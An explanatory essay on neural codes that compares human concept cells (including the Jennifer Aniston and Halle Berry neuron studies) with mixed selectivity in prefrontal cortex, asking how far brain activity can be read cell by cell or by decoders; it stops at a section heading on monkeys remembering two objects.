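# Concept Cells, Mixed Selectivity and Whether the Brain's Codes Can Be Read

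## What it means to read a neural code

A neural code is the relation between what a brain perceives, remembers or plans and the electrical activity of its nerve cells. Neuroscientists study it mostly by showing a person or an animal something and noting which cells change their activity. They agree that the activity carries the information, but they have argued for decades about how much any one cell carries.

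The medial temporal lobe comprises the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal cortex, and people need it to remember facts and events. Some human neurons there respond to one particular person or place, whether in a photograph or as a written name. Researchers first described these concept cells in 2005. The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, is involved in following rules, planning and flexible behaviour. Many neurons there have mixed selectivity, meaning that each neuron's activity depends on several variables at once and no simple label fits it. If the brain keeps most of what it knows in concept cells, an outsider with enough electrodes could hope to list its contents. It is much less clear what the outsider should look for if the brain relies mostly on neurons with mixed selectivity.

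### Spikes, tuning curves and wires

Neurons signal mainly by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. One neuron's spikes are all nearly the same size, but their timing and number vary. The usual measure is the firing rate, the number of spikes per second over a period of time. A tuning curve plots the firing rate against a property of the stimulus. In the classic case, from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on cats, a neuron in the primary visual cortex fires most to an edge at one orientation and less and less as the edge tilts away from it, which gives a bell-shaped curve.

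Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare such a neuron to a radio tuned to one station. They point out that edges tilted ten degrees to the left and ten degrees to the right of the preferred orientation produce the same firing rate, so an observer can't tell them apart from this neuron alone. A second neuron with a different preference resolves the ambiguity. They also warn against mistaking the tuning curve for the mechanism, because the curve describes how firing depends on one variable, and attention, learning and the surrounding scene can all shift it.

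To count one neuron's spikes, an experimenter needs the tip of a wire very close to the neuron, inside a living brain. Nobody implants such wires in healthy people for research, but some patients have them for a medical reason, which Rey, Ison and colleagues explain in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*. Drugs fail to control the seizures of about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can help some of them by removing the tissue where the seizures start, but must first locate it. When scans and scalp recordings leave the location uncertain, they implant electrodes deep in the brain and wait a few days or a couple of weeks until enough seizures have occurred. A bundle of wires, each 40 micrometres across, runs through each hollow electrode and sticks out a few millimetres beyond the tip, where it picks up spikes.

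Meanwhile, the patient may agree to look at pictures on a laptop. In the screening sessions of Rey and colleagues, the patient sees about 100 pictures six times each, for one second at a time, over half an hour. The pictures show celebrities, landmarks, animals and the patient's own friends and relatives. The experimenters choose them to suit the patient, because neurons in this region respond more readily to things that matter to them personally. Any picture that a neuron responds to then goes into further tests.

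A wire picks up every neuron near its tip, and spike sorting has to separate their signals. Software filters the recording, keeps the pulses that rise above the noise and groups them by shape, since spikes from different neurons look different at the same wire. Rey and colleagues describe one wire in a left hippocampus that registered 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. Sorting found five groups among them. The smallest, with 204 spikes, came from a neuron that fired on average about once every five seconds, and roughly a fifth of those spikes accompanied a picture of the Taj Mahal. That response is not visible in the unsorted record. Nearly silent neurons are easy to miss, and poor sorting tends to make cells look less selective than they are.

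Human recordings are also scarce. Florian Mormann of University Hospital Bonn recruited 110 participants in 14 years, according to The Transmitter's *Single-neuron recordings are helping to unravel complexities of human cognition*. *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie from 2,286 neurons* (Darcher, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from 29 patients who watched a whole feature film. Only 1,190 of the 2,286 units are clearly single neurons; the rest may combine the activity of several. The recordings average about 80 units per patient, from a region with roughly a billion neurons. Doctors chose every recording site on clinical grounds alone.

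Animal experiments avoid some of these limits. The Neuropixels probe is a thin silicon shank with hundreds of recording sites. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 699 of these probes, inserted into 139 mice that were turning a wheel to earn water. The probes reached 279 brain areas and yielded 621,733 units, of which 75,708 passed strict tests for a single, well-isolated neuron. Surgeons have also begun to use the probe in people during operations, where one array can record more than 100 neurons for tens of minutes (*Tracking single neurons in the human brain reveals new insight into language*, The Transmitter). The tests that define a concept cell still depend on the patients with wires, because they include showing the subject a written name, which a mouse cannot read.

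### Selective, invariant, sparse

A neuron is highly selective if few of the things an experimenter shows change its firing, as with the Taj Mahal neuron. It is invariant if it fires in the same way to different forms of one thing, such as a photograph and a written name. A neuron can easily have one property without the other. If it fires to one photograph of the Taj Mahal but not to another taken from the far side, it is selective but not invariant. A neuron that fires in the same way to every picture is invariant, but this isn't useful because its firing doesn't distinguish one picture from another.

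Sparseness is measured by the fraction of all possible stimuli to which a neuron responds; the smaller the fraction, the sparser the code. Experimenters can't show a neuron every possible stimulus, so they can only estimate this fraction, and the estimate is less reliable when they chose the hundred pictures they showed hoping for a response.

In a local code, one neuron's activity is enough to show that a given thing is present. In a distributed code, showing this takes the pattern across many neurons, each of which also takes part in the patterns for many other things. Codes can also fall between these extremes. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch describe a field divided over whether each concept is represented by thousands of neurons, or fewer, or by hundreds of millions spread through the brain.

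If a code is distributed, some later stage has to put the pieces together. The simplest model of how it might do so is a linear readout: multiply each neuron's firing rate by a weight, add up the products and compare the total with a threshold. For three neurons with rates r₁, r₂ and r₃, the readout reports "yes" when

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ > θ

where the w's are the weights and θ is the threshold. A single downstream neuron could do roughly this, with the strengths of its incoming connections as the weights. That is why Kriegeskorte and Wei count a linear decoder as biologically plausible, and why so many experiments use one to estimate what the rest of the brain can extract.

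### Grandmother cells and cell assemblies

The idea that one cell might stand for one thing is older than the first recording of a single cell. William James wrote in 1890 of a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness attaches. The physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in 1940 in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell" (Gross, 2002, *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*).

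Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, proposed a mechanism for the democracy. He was puzzled that some brain operations did so little harm. One man had an IQ of 160 or higher after surgeons removed a prefrontal lobe, and a woman who had lost the entire right half of her cortex scored 115. Their concepts, whatever those are physically, had survived the loss of a great many cells. Hebb proposed that any stimulation that recurs often enough slowly builds a "cell-assembly", a diffuse structure of neurons across the cortex and deeper regions that can act briefly as a closed system. One assembly helps to set off the next, and a series of them is a train of thought. On this theory, no single nerve cell is essential to any habit or perception.

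In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that single neurons represent whole perceptions, such as faces, hands, emotional expressions and places. He was extending Hubel and Wiesel's finding that cells at successive stages of the visual system have more and more specific preferences. He called his proposed neurons gnostic units and expected them to lie together in "gnostic fields", so that damage to one field would leave a patient unable to recognise one kind of thing. He already knew of such cases from the clinic. Charles Gross and his colleagues soon found neurons in the monkey's temporal lobe that fired selectively to faces and hands, which Konorski took as confirmation. By Gross's own account, these cells matched Konorski's idea only loosely, since even the most selective face cells usually fire, more weakly, to a variety of faces.

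The name that stuck, "grandmother cell", comes from a joke Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however she appears. He destroys them in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday but has no idea who cooked them. He still understands what a mother is but no longer has any concept of his own. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells.

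Barlow proposed a more cautious version of the idea in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). He held that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons. Each of these neurons stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the events a word symbolises, and a high firing rate means high certainty that the pattern is present. Barlow did not think one cell could capture a whole percept, so he called these neurons "cardinal" cells, since cardinals are more numerous than popes and rank below them. Even so, his view comes close to implying that the brain's code has a dictionary, which would list what each of these neurons stands for.

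Hebb's patients do not refute any of this, because neither Lettvin nor Barlow supposed that the brain relies on a single cell to represent each concept. Lettvin's Portnoy had thousands of mother cells, and losing a few would have done him no harm. The two camps disagree about whether the cells are interchangeable. As Gross defines the term, all the grandmother cells for one grandmother have the same response properties, so an observer who understands one understands them all. In an ensemble, each cell responds somewhat differently, one to wrinkles, another to white hair, another to several old women, and only the combination identifies the grandmother.

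Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, objects that neuroscientists never settled what a grandmother cell was supposed to do. For example, it was unclear whether the cell would respond to her voice or to the smell of her house, and to one grandmother or to grandmothers in general. Barwich also wants to distinguish gnostic units from grandmother cells, because the two ideas imply different processes. The complaint about vagueness is fair, and it is a good reason to argue instead about selectivity and invariance, which experiments can measure. Whether concept cells should be called grandmother cells is a separate dispute.

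### Three things "readable" can mean

Much of the disagreement over whether anyone could read the brain comes from using "read" for different achievements. An invented example helps distinguish them. A person watches film scenes, each set in a kitchen or a garden, by day or by night. Some scenes include a woman called Ana. Neuron 1 fires at 20 spikes per second whenever Ana is present and is silent otherwise. The firing rates of neurons 2 and 3 do not depend on whether Ana is present, and are as follows, in spikes per second.

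| Scene | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum | Neuron 2 minus neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, day | 16 | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| Kitchen, night | 8 | 16 | 24 | −8 |
| Garden, day | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Garden, night | 0 | 8 | 8 | −8 |

A code is *readable cell by cell* if an observer can state what a neuron's firing means by studying that neuron alone. Neuron 1 can be read this way, because after seeing enough scenes the observer can label it "Ana" and be right from then on. When neuron 2 fires at 8 spikes per second, the scene may be a kitchen at night or a garden by day, and the observer cannot tell which from neuron 2 alone, however long they study it.

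A code is *readable with known labels* if an observer can recover a variable from many neurons after training a decoder on examples already labelled with it. Here the observer has a list of scenes marked "kitchen" or "garden" and has a computer search for weights that separate them. The computer finds that adding neurons 2 and 3 and setting the threshold at 16 gives the right answer every time. This method recovers only variables the observer has thought to label, so an observer who never thought of marking scenes as day or night would not learn that the same two neurons also carry the time of day.

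In the film recordings from Bonn, Darcher and colleagues labelled every frame for 53 features, including characters, settings and camera cuts, and trained decoders to predict these features from the neurons' activity. Individual neurons reliably marked the boundaries between events, while information about characters and settings depended more on the activity of the population. Neighbouring moments of a film resemble each other, so a decoder scores misleadingly well when tested on frames close to those it was trained on. The group had to leave 32-second gaps between training and test material to get trustworthy scores.

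A code is *readable without labels* if an observer can find out what variables a population encodes without having named them beforehand. The code in the example is readable in this way. Plotting neuron 2 against neuron 3 over a few hundred scenes gives four clumps of points at the corners of a tilted square, which suggests two independent yes-or-no variables. The observer then goes back to the film and sees that the clumps along one side of the square are all kitchens and those along a neighbouring side are all daytime. This case is easy because it has only two neurons, two variables and no noise. With thousands of neurons, the points may not form a visible square, or the scenes along one side may share something for which the observer has no word.

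A code can gain one of these kinds of readability without changing in any other way. Suppose we replace neurons 2 and 3 with one that fires only to kitchens and another that fires only by day, each at about 11 spikes per second. The four corners of the square are as far apart as before, and a linear readout can extract the same information. Kriegeskorte and Wei make the general point that different sets of tuned neurons can produce the same geometry. The person would behave identically with either pair, but only the new pair can be read cell by cell.

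He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) observe that neuroscientists have often found the activity of individual neurons insufficient for understanding how a system computes, and that researchers who study artificial neural networks have run into the same problem. Suppose engineers build a human-like learner, an artificial system whose learning algorithms work on the same principles as the human brain's, and it comes to sort, name and reason about things as people do. Its builders could record every unit at every moment, rather than just 80 neurons out of a billion. Its behaviour would show that it has the distinction between kitchens and gardens, and the concept of a grandmother, in some form that its later stages can use. Does it follow that people could find those concepts inside it?

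## The case that single neurons stand for concepts

The most hopeful answer to whether the brain's codes can be read is that people have neurons that each stand for one concept. If they do, at least one system with human concepts keeps them in a form that an outsider can label. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried, Christof Koch and Florian Mormann are the leading advocates of the view that people have these "concept cells" and that the brain builds its memories of events out of them. There is strong evidence that the cells exist. The evidence about their role in memory is newer and more limited, though it has improved a good deal since 2024.

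### The Jennifer Aniston experiment

By 2000 the group had found neurons that fired to many pictures within a broad category, such as faces or animals, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concept cells help your brain abstract information and build memories* (2025). A few units in their earlier recordings were much more selective. One responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton, and another, in a different patient, only to the Beatles. Nobody had been looking for such responses, so Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues designed an experiment to look for them, which they reported in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005).

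The researchers recorded from eight epilepsy patients in 21 testing sessions. Before testing, they screened each patient with about 94 pictures and kept those that made at least one unit respond. They then showed three to eight photographs of each person or thing in those pictures, chosen to differ as much as possible in clothing, size and angle. In 18 sessions they also showed written names. The patients only had to press a key to report whether a picture contained a human face, which they could do without knowing whose face it was.

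A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median spike count over six showings was at least two and exceeded its average baseline by five standard deviations. The count covered the period from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to fewer than 3% of the pictures.

That establishes selectivity but not invariance, which the group tested separately. One patient saw seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and 80 other pictures. For a given threshold number of spikes, the hit rate is the fraction of Aniston pictures that drew more spikes than the threshold, and the false positive rate is the corresponding fraction of the other pictures. Plotting one rate against the other as the threshold is lowered traces a curve. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly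 picked Aniston picture drew more spikes than a randomly picked other one, with ties counting as half, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The group repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of seven pictures and called the unit invariant only if the area for the Aniston set was larger than all 99 others.

A unit can be extremely selective and still fail this test. One that fired to a single Aniston photograph and to nothing else would have an area of only 1/7 + ½ × 6/7, or about 0.57. It would fail because around eight of the 99 random sets would include the same photograph by chance and score just as well.

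Fifty-one of the 132 responsive units passed, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Of the 51, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food items.

The Aniston neuron was in the left posterior hippocampus of one patient. At rest it fired about once every 35 seconds. Between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a picture of Aniston appeared, it fired nearly five times on average. It responded to all seven photographs of her alone, which gave an area under the ROC curve of exactly 1. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, which is odd if the cell stands for her.

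A neuron in another patient's right anterior hippocampus is better evidence. It fired to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, but not to pictures of anyone else as Catwoman. It also fired to the letters "Halle Berry". A face and a string of letters have no visual feature in common that could explain this, and Rey and colleagues, in their review, treat responses to names as more conclusive than responses to any number of varied photographs. But in the 2005 study, only eight of the 132 responsive units fired both to an individual and to that individual's name, and six of the eight were in the hippocampus.

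One patient mistook pictures of the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a unit in the patient's left anterior hippocampus fired to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". The unit seems to have responded in line with the patient's mistake. But the patient presumably confused the buildings because they look alike, so the responses to the photographs alone can't show whether the unit tracked the patient's belief or the buildings' appearance. The unit may also have combined signals from several neurons.

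Four years later the group added sound to the tests. In *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2009) presented three pictures of each person, their written name and their name spoken by a computer. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes their description of two of the cells. One, in the left anterior hippocampus, responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. The other, in the entorhinal cortex, responded to Saddam Hussein's pictures and to his written and spoken name, but to nothing else in the session. Zimmer (2009) reports in *The legend of grandmother cells continues* that some neurons responded to the researchers themselves, whom the patients had met only a day or two before, so such a response does not require years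 of exposure to a person.

### Signs that the cells follow meaning

The timing of concept cells is evidence against the idea that they help to recognise what is in a picture. They typically begin to fire 300 to 400 milliseconds after the picture appears, which Mormann (2025), in *Single-neuron correlates of perception and memory in the human medial temporal lobe*, calls far longer than recognising an object requires. If he is right, the brain has already worked out who is in the picture by the time the cell fires, and the cell receives the result. A sceptic could still suppose that the cells respond to names because names call up pictures.

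The firing also depends on whether the person notices the picture. *The Cellular Hallmarks of Consciousness*, in The Scientist, describes an experiment in Bonn in which patients reported whether they had seen a flashed image. When they had not, neurons in the medial temporal lobe still fired, but later and more weakly, so the difference was one of degree. Because the image reached the eye either way, the image alone does not explain this difference.

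Memory can activate concept cells without a picture. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, had patients learn a short illustrated story and then recall its items in order. After each attempt, the patients saw the correct picture as feedback. In the five seconds before the picture appeared, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more when the next item was their preferred one than when it was another. One neuron's firing rate began to rise several seconds before the picture appeared. Neurons in the parahippocampal cortex showed no such effect, although many of them had responded selectively to the pictures.

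One of these experiments tested the response to "he", a word that looks the same whoever it refers to. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from the hippocampus of 22 patients as they read pairs of sentences. The first sentence named two characters and the second referred to one of them with a pronoun. Dolan (2024) gives an example in *Concept cells and pronouns*: Shrek and Fiona went to a restaurant, and he ordered a drink. A neuron that preferred Shrek fired at his name, quietened, and fired again at "he". It did not fire at "she", nor at "he" when the first sentence had left Shrek out, according to ScienceAlert's *Pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains, study finds*. These two controls rule out a cell that responds to any pronoun after Shrek's name and a cell that responds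 to male pronouns in general.

When a cell responded strongly to the pronoun, the patient was also more likely to correctly identify who had ordered the drink. Some sentences named two men, so that "he" could mean either, and the patients chose which one they had pictured. When they chose Shrek, the Shrek neuron had fired more strongly at his name, before the pronoun appeared. It looks as if patients tended to choose the man whose concept was more active at the start.

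The experiment was a limited test of how selective these neurons were, because each session used only three characters. Preferring one name out of three is a much weaker property than preferring one picture out of 90. The group analysed 307 hippocampal units and recorded separately which ones also qualified as concept cells. The experiment's clearest result is that hippocampal firing follows which character a word refers to, whatever the exact tuning of each cell.

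The same sensitivity to thought can make a cell fire at a picture of something other than its concept, which would look like an error to someone who knew only what was on the screen. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept neurons in 12 patients who were comparing pictures. Thirty-three of the neurons also fired, after a delay, to pictures of other things when the task required comparing them with the neuron's own concept.

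### Pointers and overlapping assemblies

A person who loses these cells can still keep the concepts, unlike Lettvin's Portnoy, who remembered the blintzes but not the mother. The cells therefore can't simply be the concepts. In the 1950s, surgeons treated a patient's epilepsy by removing the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. The patient, known as H.M., could no longer form new memories of events, but *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) reports that he did about as well as healthy people on tests of general knowledge. He knew that he had once had a birthday party, but not where it was or who came.

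Arruda and Quian Quiroga therefore propose a narrower role for concept cells, as pointers to knowledge stored in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The neocortex holds details, such as a face, a voice or the taste of an apple, as well as categories (an apple is a fruit, and a fruit is a food). A concept cell carries almost no detail itself, but its firing helps reactivate the cortical network that does. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, argue that this lack of sensory detail helps memory, and that a full memory involves both the invariant cells and the cortex.

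Pointers would be useful because the brain can link them quickly. Many cells make up the assembly for one concept, and the assemblies for two related concepts partly overlap. If someone meets a friend, Ana, in a café, some neurons in the Ana assembly begin to fire for the café too. When the person next walks past the café, those shared neurons fire and help activate the rest of the Ana assembly, which reactivates the representations of her face and voice in the cortex. The overlap presumably has to stay small, because if the assemblies shared most of their cells, the person could not think of one concept without the other. Unlike Hebb's cell-assemblies, which form slowly, these have to gain a new link from a single meeting.

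The tuning of individual cells fits this picture rather well. One neuron that fired to Jennifer Aniston also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*, but not to others in the cast. A neuron that stood for the category "the cast of *Friends*" would have fired to the rest of the cast too. Another neuron fired to photographs of Mr. T, to his written name and to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three men appeared in the *Rocky* films. A third fired to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, the star of the comedy *Airplane!* Arruda and Quian Quiroga interpret these responses as traces of an individual's experience, but say they can't tell whether the Nielsen response comes from seeing the film or just from knowing that he was in it.

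A better test is to teach patients a new association and see whether a neuron's response changes. In an experiment by Matias Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried that the review describes, patients learned to pair a picture that a neuron responded to with one that it did not, and the neuron began to respond to both. If the new picture only reminded patients of the old one, the neuron should respond to it later, because recall takes time. In about half of the cases, the two delays were statistically indistinguishable, which suggests that the neuron's own tuning had changed. Recall could still explain the other cases.

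### Concept cells while memories form

If memories of events consist of links between concept cells, the activity of those cells during an event should affect whether the person remembers it. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, tested this with 13 patients and 3,681 units. Patients saw pictures one at a time in the squares of a three-by-three grid and had to remember where each picture had been. They then counted backwards in threes for 15 seconds, which prevented rehearsal. The software kept adjusting the difficulty so that patients would get about half the answers right, giving the experimenters similar numbers of remembered and forgotten pictures to compare.

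Neurons in the amygdala, hippocampus and entorhinal cortex that preferred a certain picture fired more strongly when the patient would later remember its location. The difference mostly arose after the initial burst of firing, so the cells responded to the picture whether or not its location was later remembered. In the parahippocampal cortex, 8.8% of neurons preferred particular squares of the grid. These also fired more on remembered trials, but later, at a little over a second. Neurons without a preference for any picture or square showed a much smaller effect or none. Mackay and colleagues conclude that separate cells represent the picture and its location, and that their joint activity links the two.

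Attention could explain part of this. Patients were slower to tap the picture on trials they later forgot, and a patient who is not paying attention may well have both weaker firing and a worse memory. Mackay and colleagues also did not test these neurons with written names. They expect most of the neurons to be concept cells because most such neurons in earlier studies were.

Estimates of how common concept cells are depend heavily on the criterion used to identify them. In their story experiment, Niediek and colleagues tracked 1,415 units in 17 patients from evening to morning (a version from January 2026 counted 1,433). They found 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those (27%) also responded to the written name. Mackay and colleagues cite a much higher figure, 72%, from the 2009 experiment, but that figure refers to different pictures of the same thing.

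The patients learned a story of six to twelve slides that featured pictures their own neurons had responded to, and could recite it almost perfectly. During the slow-wave sleep that followed, hippocampal concept cells for items in the story tended to fire together. The correlation between two cells' spike counts, measured in quarter-second windows, averaged 0.039, against 0.018 for pairs of unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates. During ripples, brief high-frequency bursts in the hippocampus that researchers associate with memory storage in rodents, the correlation rose to 0.182, against 0.040 for the unresponsive pairs. Many pairs of neurons that had responded to a single picture also fired in quick succession, usually within 25 milliseconds, close enough to change the strength of the connections between them.

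These averages come from only 13 or 14 pairs of concept cells. The comparison with unresponsive neurons also does not show whether the story made the cells fire together or whether they would have done so anyway. To check, the group took a larger set of selective neurons and tested whether pairs that fired together during recall also did so at other times. The correlation was about as large for the period before the patients had seen the story (0.220) as for slow-wave sleep (0.202). Only the sleep correlation was statistically significant, because far fewer pairs were available for the earlier period. The experiment shows that concept cells fire together during sleep, but it is much less convincing as evidence that the evening's story was the reason.

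When a rat runs along a track, neurons in its hippocampus fire one after another as it passes each place, and they repeat the sequence when it sleeps. The cells in the patients' hippocampus did not replay the story this way. Only 11 of 28 pairs fired in the order of the story, no better than chance. Niediek and colleagues attribute the difference to when the cells become tied to what they represent. The rat's neurons already have a preferred firing order, and the brain assigns them to places along a new path as needed. The human cells already responded to their pictures and names before the patient had seen the story, so the brain could not assign them to match the order of its plot.

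### How a concept gets its cell

A neuron for Jennifer Aniston develops after birth, but it already exists by the time a patient reaches the hospital. To watch a concept cell form, researchers need a concept that is new to every patient. *The Emergence of Concept Cells in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, a 2026 conference poster from UniDistance Suisse in Switzerland, describes such an experiment. Over several days, patients learn from feedback to sort cartoon monsters into two invented families based on a mixture of features. Before and after each training session, they sort monsters they have never seen, so they can't succeed by memorising individual ones.

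The patients learned the families within the first few sessions. Neurons selective for a family seem to have emerged early in learning, and activity across the whole recorded population reflected the families' structure. The poster calls the neural evidence preliminary and gives no numbers. If the result holds, it would tie the appearance of a selective cell to the moment when behaviour first shows the concept, which would be important for anyone hoping to find concepts in a learning system. It would also extend the case from individuals, such as Oprah Winfrey, to categories that a person has to work out.

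Proponents do not quite agree on how fixed the cells are afterwards. Mackay and colleagues can follow the same response for hours or even days, and describe the cells as permanently assigned to their content. Arruda and Quian Quiroga stress how readily a cell takes on a second concept after a single experience. Both can be right if a cell keeps its old associations as it adds new ones, but then a complete label for the cell may become incomplete within days.

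### What a labelled cell would report

These findings are attractive to anyone who wants to read a brain, because they suggest it could be done one cell at a time. The observer shows a patient pictures and names, finds a neuron that fires for Halle Berry in every form, and labels it with her name. From then on, its spikes indicate that the concept of Halle Berry is active, whether the patient is looking at her, reading "she" in a sentence about her, or trying to remember who was in a film. The label is an ordinary word, and the observer needs no decoder. These cells are also in the part of the brain where reading them would be most useful. Fried told Science News, in *Personable Brain Cells*, that they work with "abstract information about what already has been seen".

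Even if everything their proponents say is true, concept cells point to a concept without carrying its details. They would show an observer who or what is on a patient's mind, but not what the patient thinks about it. An observer recording from every concept cell would have a running list of topics, such as Ana, the café and an aeroplane, but would need other information to learn whether the patient likes Ana or plans to meet her again. Labelling a cell with a concept also assumes that the cell responds consistently and only to that concept. This is open to dispute, because the cell may respond to other things and its firing may change with context.

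Most neurons never get a label. In the 2005 experiment, 861 of the 993 units responded to none of the pictures. Niediek and colleagues point out that any unresponsive neuron might have been a concept cell if the experimenters had shown the right thing. This is a reasonable defence, because a hundred pictures can't cover everything a person knows. But no recording session could refute it, and a quite different account of what those neurons do remains possible.

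## The case that neurons must mix variables

The neurons that researchers never manage to label may respond to combinations of variables, such as a certain object seen second in a certain task. Showing single pictures cannot reveal such responses. Stefano Fusi of Columbia University, Earl Miller of MIT and Mattia Rigotti of IBM Research argue that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations, and that flexible behaviour depends on this. In their view, a brain whose neurons each responded to only one variable could hold all the information it needed and still be unable to use it.

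The idea met resistance. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) recall in *Mixed selectivity* that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge". Their argument starts with a problem small enough to work through by hand.

### A choice that specialised neurons cannot support

Mice learn which foods are safe by smelling them on one another's breath. Suppose a mouse that has never eaten banana or strawberry smells one of them on another mouse's breath and then finds one of the two fruits. It should eat the fruit if it matches the smell and otherwise leave it alone. Neuron a fires (a = 1) if the breath smelled of strawberry and is silent (a = 0) if it smelled of banana. Neuron b does the same for the fruit the mouse has found. A downstream neuron that stops the mouse from eating should fire when exactly one of a and b is 1, a rule called exclusive-or.

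| Breath | Fruit | a | b | a × b | Avoid? | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Banana | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Strawberry | Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Banana | Strawberry | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Strawberry | Strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | 0 |

On a plot of a against b, the four situations are the corners of a square. A linear readout is a straight line across the plot, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer yes or no to four situations, and a line can produce 14 of them. It can leave all four corners on the same side (two ways), cut off a single corner (eight ways) or separate two neighboring corners from the other two (four ways). It can't separate one diagonal pair of corners from the other, which rules out "avoid a mismatch" and its opposite.

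The algebra gives the same result. The readout fires for both mismatches only if w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be more than 2θ. It stays silent when a and b are both silent only if θ ≥ 0, and when both fire only if w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. No weights meet all of these conditions, and adding more neurons like a or b doesn't help.

A third neuron that fires only when a and b both fire has the rate a × b. Adding it lifts one corner of the square out of the plane, so the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. A flat surface can separate any group of these corners from the rest, so all 16 answers are possible. For exclusive-or, the readout computes a + b − 2ab and sets its threshold at one half. Since a and b already specify the situation completely, the third neuron only puts that information in a form that a simple readout can use.

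As the number of variables grows, a linear readout of specialized neurons can make a rapidly shrinking share of the possible divisions. With three yes-or-no variables, each with its own neuron, it can make 104 of 256. With four, it can make 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3%.

Some neuron has to mix the variables, because the behaviour depends on them jointly. This holds even if real neurons are not linear readouts. Their branching inputs, the dendrites, may well do more than add, in which case a single downstream neuron could compute exclusive-or directly from a and b. But that neuron would fire for combinations of breath and fruit, so the mixing would still happen, one step later.

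The fruit problem doesn't establish the widespread and varied mixing that Fusi and his colleagues argue for. A brain that only ever faced that problem could manage with a few mixed neurons of exactly the right kind, as Tye and colleagues acknowledge. Their case for widespread and varied mixing rests on flexibility. If the same neurons have to support many tasks, including some the animal has not met yet, it helps if a linear readout can extract almost any division from the population. The brain can then learn a new task by adjusting only the weights of a readout.

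### Linear and nonlinear mixing

For two yes-or-no variables, any neuron's firing rate fits the formula

r = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab

A neuron has pure selectivity if only one of w₁ and w₂ is nonzero and w₃ is zero. It has linear mixed selectivity if w₁ and w₂ are both nonzero and w₃ is zero, so that the response is a weighted sum of separate effects. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if w₃ is nonzero. An experimenter can find w₃ by taking the rate when both variables are 1, subtracting the two rates when only one is 1, and adding the rate when neither is.

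For neuron 2 in the invented film example, this gives 16 − 8 − 8 + 0 = 0, so its mixing is linear. Neuron 3's mixing is also linear, so a linear readout of the two neurons can't pick out kitchens by day together with gardens by night.

The two kinds of mixing differ in their effect on dimensionality, the number of independent directions that a population's activity patterns span across conditions. If every neuron is pure or linear, the pattern for any situation is a fixed starting pattern, plus a second pattern if a = 1, plus a third if b = 1. The four patterns then form the corners of a parallelogram, which has two dimensions however many neurons there are. Nonlinear neurons can add a third dimension, the most that four points can span. The neurons also have to differ from one another, because a thousand copies of the same neuron add no more dimensions than one.

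Linear mixing therefore gives a readout no advantage over pure selectivity, and it tends to use more energy because firing rates can't go below zero. In the film example, the two mixed neurons together average 16 spikes per second, while the pure pair that could replace them would average about 11.

Whether a neuron counts as mixed also depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is mixed if written praise and spoken praise count as separate variables, but pure if praise counts as one. Similarly, a neuron that fires to Halle Berry's face and to her written name can be described as mixing two kinds of stimulus or as purely selective for one person. Dimensionality is a safer measure in this respect, because it depends on the set of situations, not on what the variables are called.

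### Monkeys remembering two objects

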